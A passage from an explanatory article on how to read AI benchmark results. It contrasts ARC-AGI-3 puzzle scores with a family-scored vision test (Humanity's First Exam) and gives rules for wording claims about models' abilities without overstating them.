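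A proper study would need to score dozens of models on the games and on later tasks of other kinds, controlling for general ability. Otherwise the correlation would mostly reflect that more capable models do better on both.

### Easy pictures that strong models misread

Tests of simple vision are a useful check because they cover what the ARC-AGI-3 format leaves out. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published the most detailed one, *Humanity's First Exam*. It has 544 short questions that people usually find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

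The researchers put each question to a model six times. They report the ordinary success rate on a single try and a much stricter *family* score, the probability that the model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions four times. If a question has c correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

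where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The family score multiplies this over the four questions. If a model gets 23 of its 24 answers right in a family, the question with the error contributes C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, so the family scores only 33%. The measure suits a user who needs a task done correctly every time.

The table sets the family scores beside the best listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of the same models.

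| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | First Exam, single try | First Exam, all 16 right | Vision questions, all 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 94.1% | 76.6% | 66.7% |

Models that score within three points of each other on ARC-AGI-3 are 28 points apart on the vision questions. The ranking is almost the same on both tests, but near the maximum score, a single unfinished ARC-AGI-3 level could change the order.

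About 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models tested were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Another AI model classified the errors by cause, and a second one put the visual share at 72%. More reasoning helps a model work out a puzzle's rules but does little if the model has misread the picture. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical questions but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

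The exam doesn't show that these models are worse than people overall. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than any of the five models in the table got on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had picked questions that most people could answer and earlier models sometimes got wrong. The exam is useful because it shows that people and models have different weaknesses. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and symbols, and the models did the reverse. ARC-AGI-3 depends most on the skills that models do best on.

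Two other tests from 2026 also show weaknesses in models' vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 short questions about things that people see without effort, and reports consistent failures by current models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at intuitive visual tasks. Perception accounted for 53% of the failures, missing what a scene implies for 41%, and abstract reasoning for only 5%.

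Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong answers, the model either answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed, or accepted a false premise. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same kind of mistake when it searched Pokémon for a drink that exists only in the remakes. An agent that learns new rules well in a world designed to be unfamiliar may still apply old ones in a world that looks familiar, as most commercial games do.

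### How to word a claim

These rules keep a claim within its evidence:

1. **Name the kind of game.** "Turn-based grid puzzles" and "3D survival games" are classes that someone has sampled. "Unseen environments" covers everything from noughts and crosses to the real world.
2. **Say who had not seen the games.** They may be new to the model's training data, to its developers or to both, and the reader should know whether anyone outside the company could check.
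3. **Credit the system that played.** If the score depends on a harness, the claim is about the model in that harness.
4. **Explain "human level".** The reader needs to know which people, how many of them finished, and whether the comparison counts moves, time or money.
5. **Don't promise reliability on the strength of an average.** A 97% success rate on single questions can go with a much lower chance of getting every one of a series right.
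6. **Bring separate evidence for tasks outside games.** A gain on an office or coding test is better support for a claim about work than any game score.
7. **Apply the same standard to failure.** GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was partly a result of a harness that discarded its reasoning, so it was poor evidence that the model could not learn.

Consider a sentence that combines claims from the days after Astra's launch, including the comparison of scores from two different harnesses.

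> AI has reached human-level general intelligence, scoring 99.9% on games it had never seen, up from 7.8% in July.

A version that the evidence supports is longer:

ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based puzzles that models receive as text. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 55 hidden games, using the same harness in which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in July. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, Astra scored up to 99.9%. In one such run, it needed fewer moves than the median successful first-time player on 96% of levels. These scores are strong evidence that Astra quickly learns the rules of unfamiliar puzzles of this kind. They do not measure play from video or in real time, and outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games.

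"GPT-6 Astra learns new grid puzzles in fewer moves than most people who solve them" is an accurate one-sentence summary, and it is still impressive.
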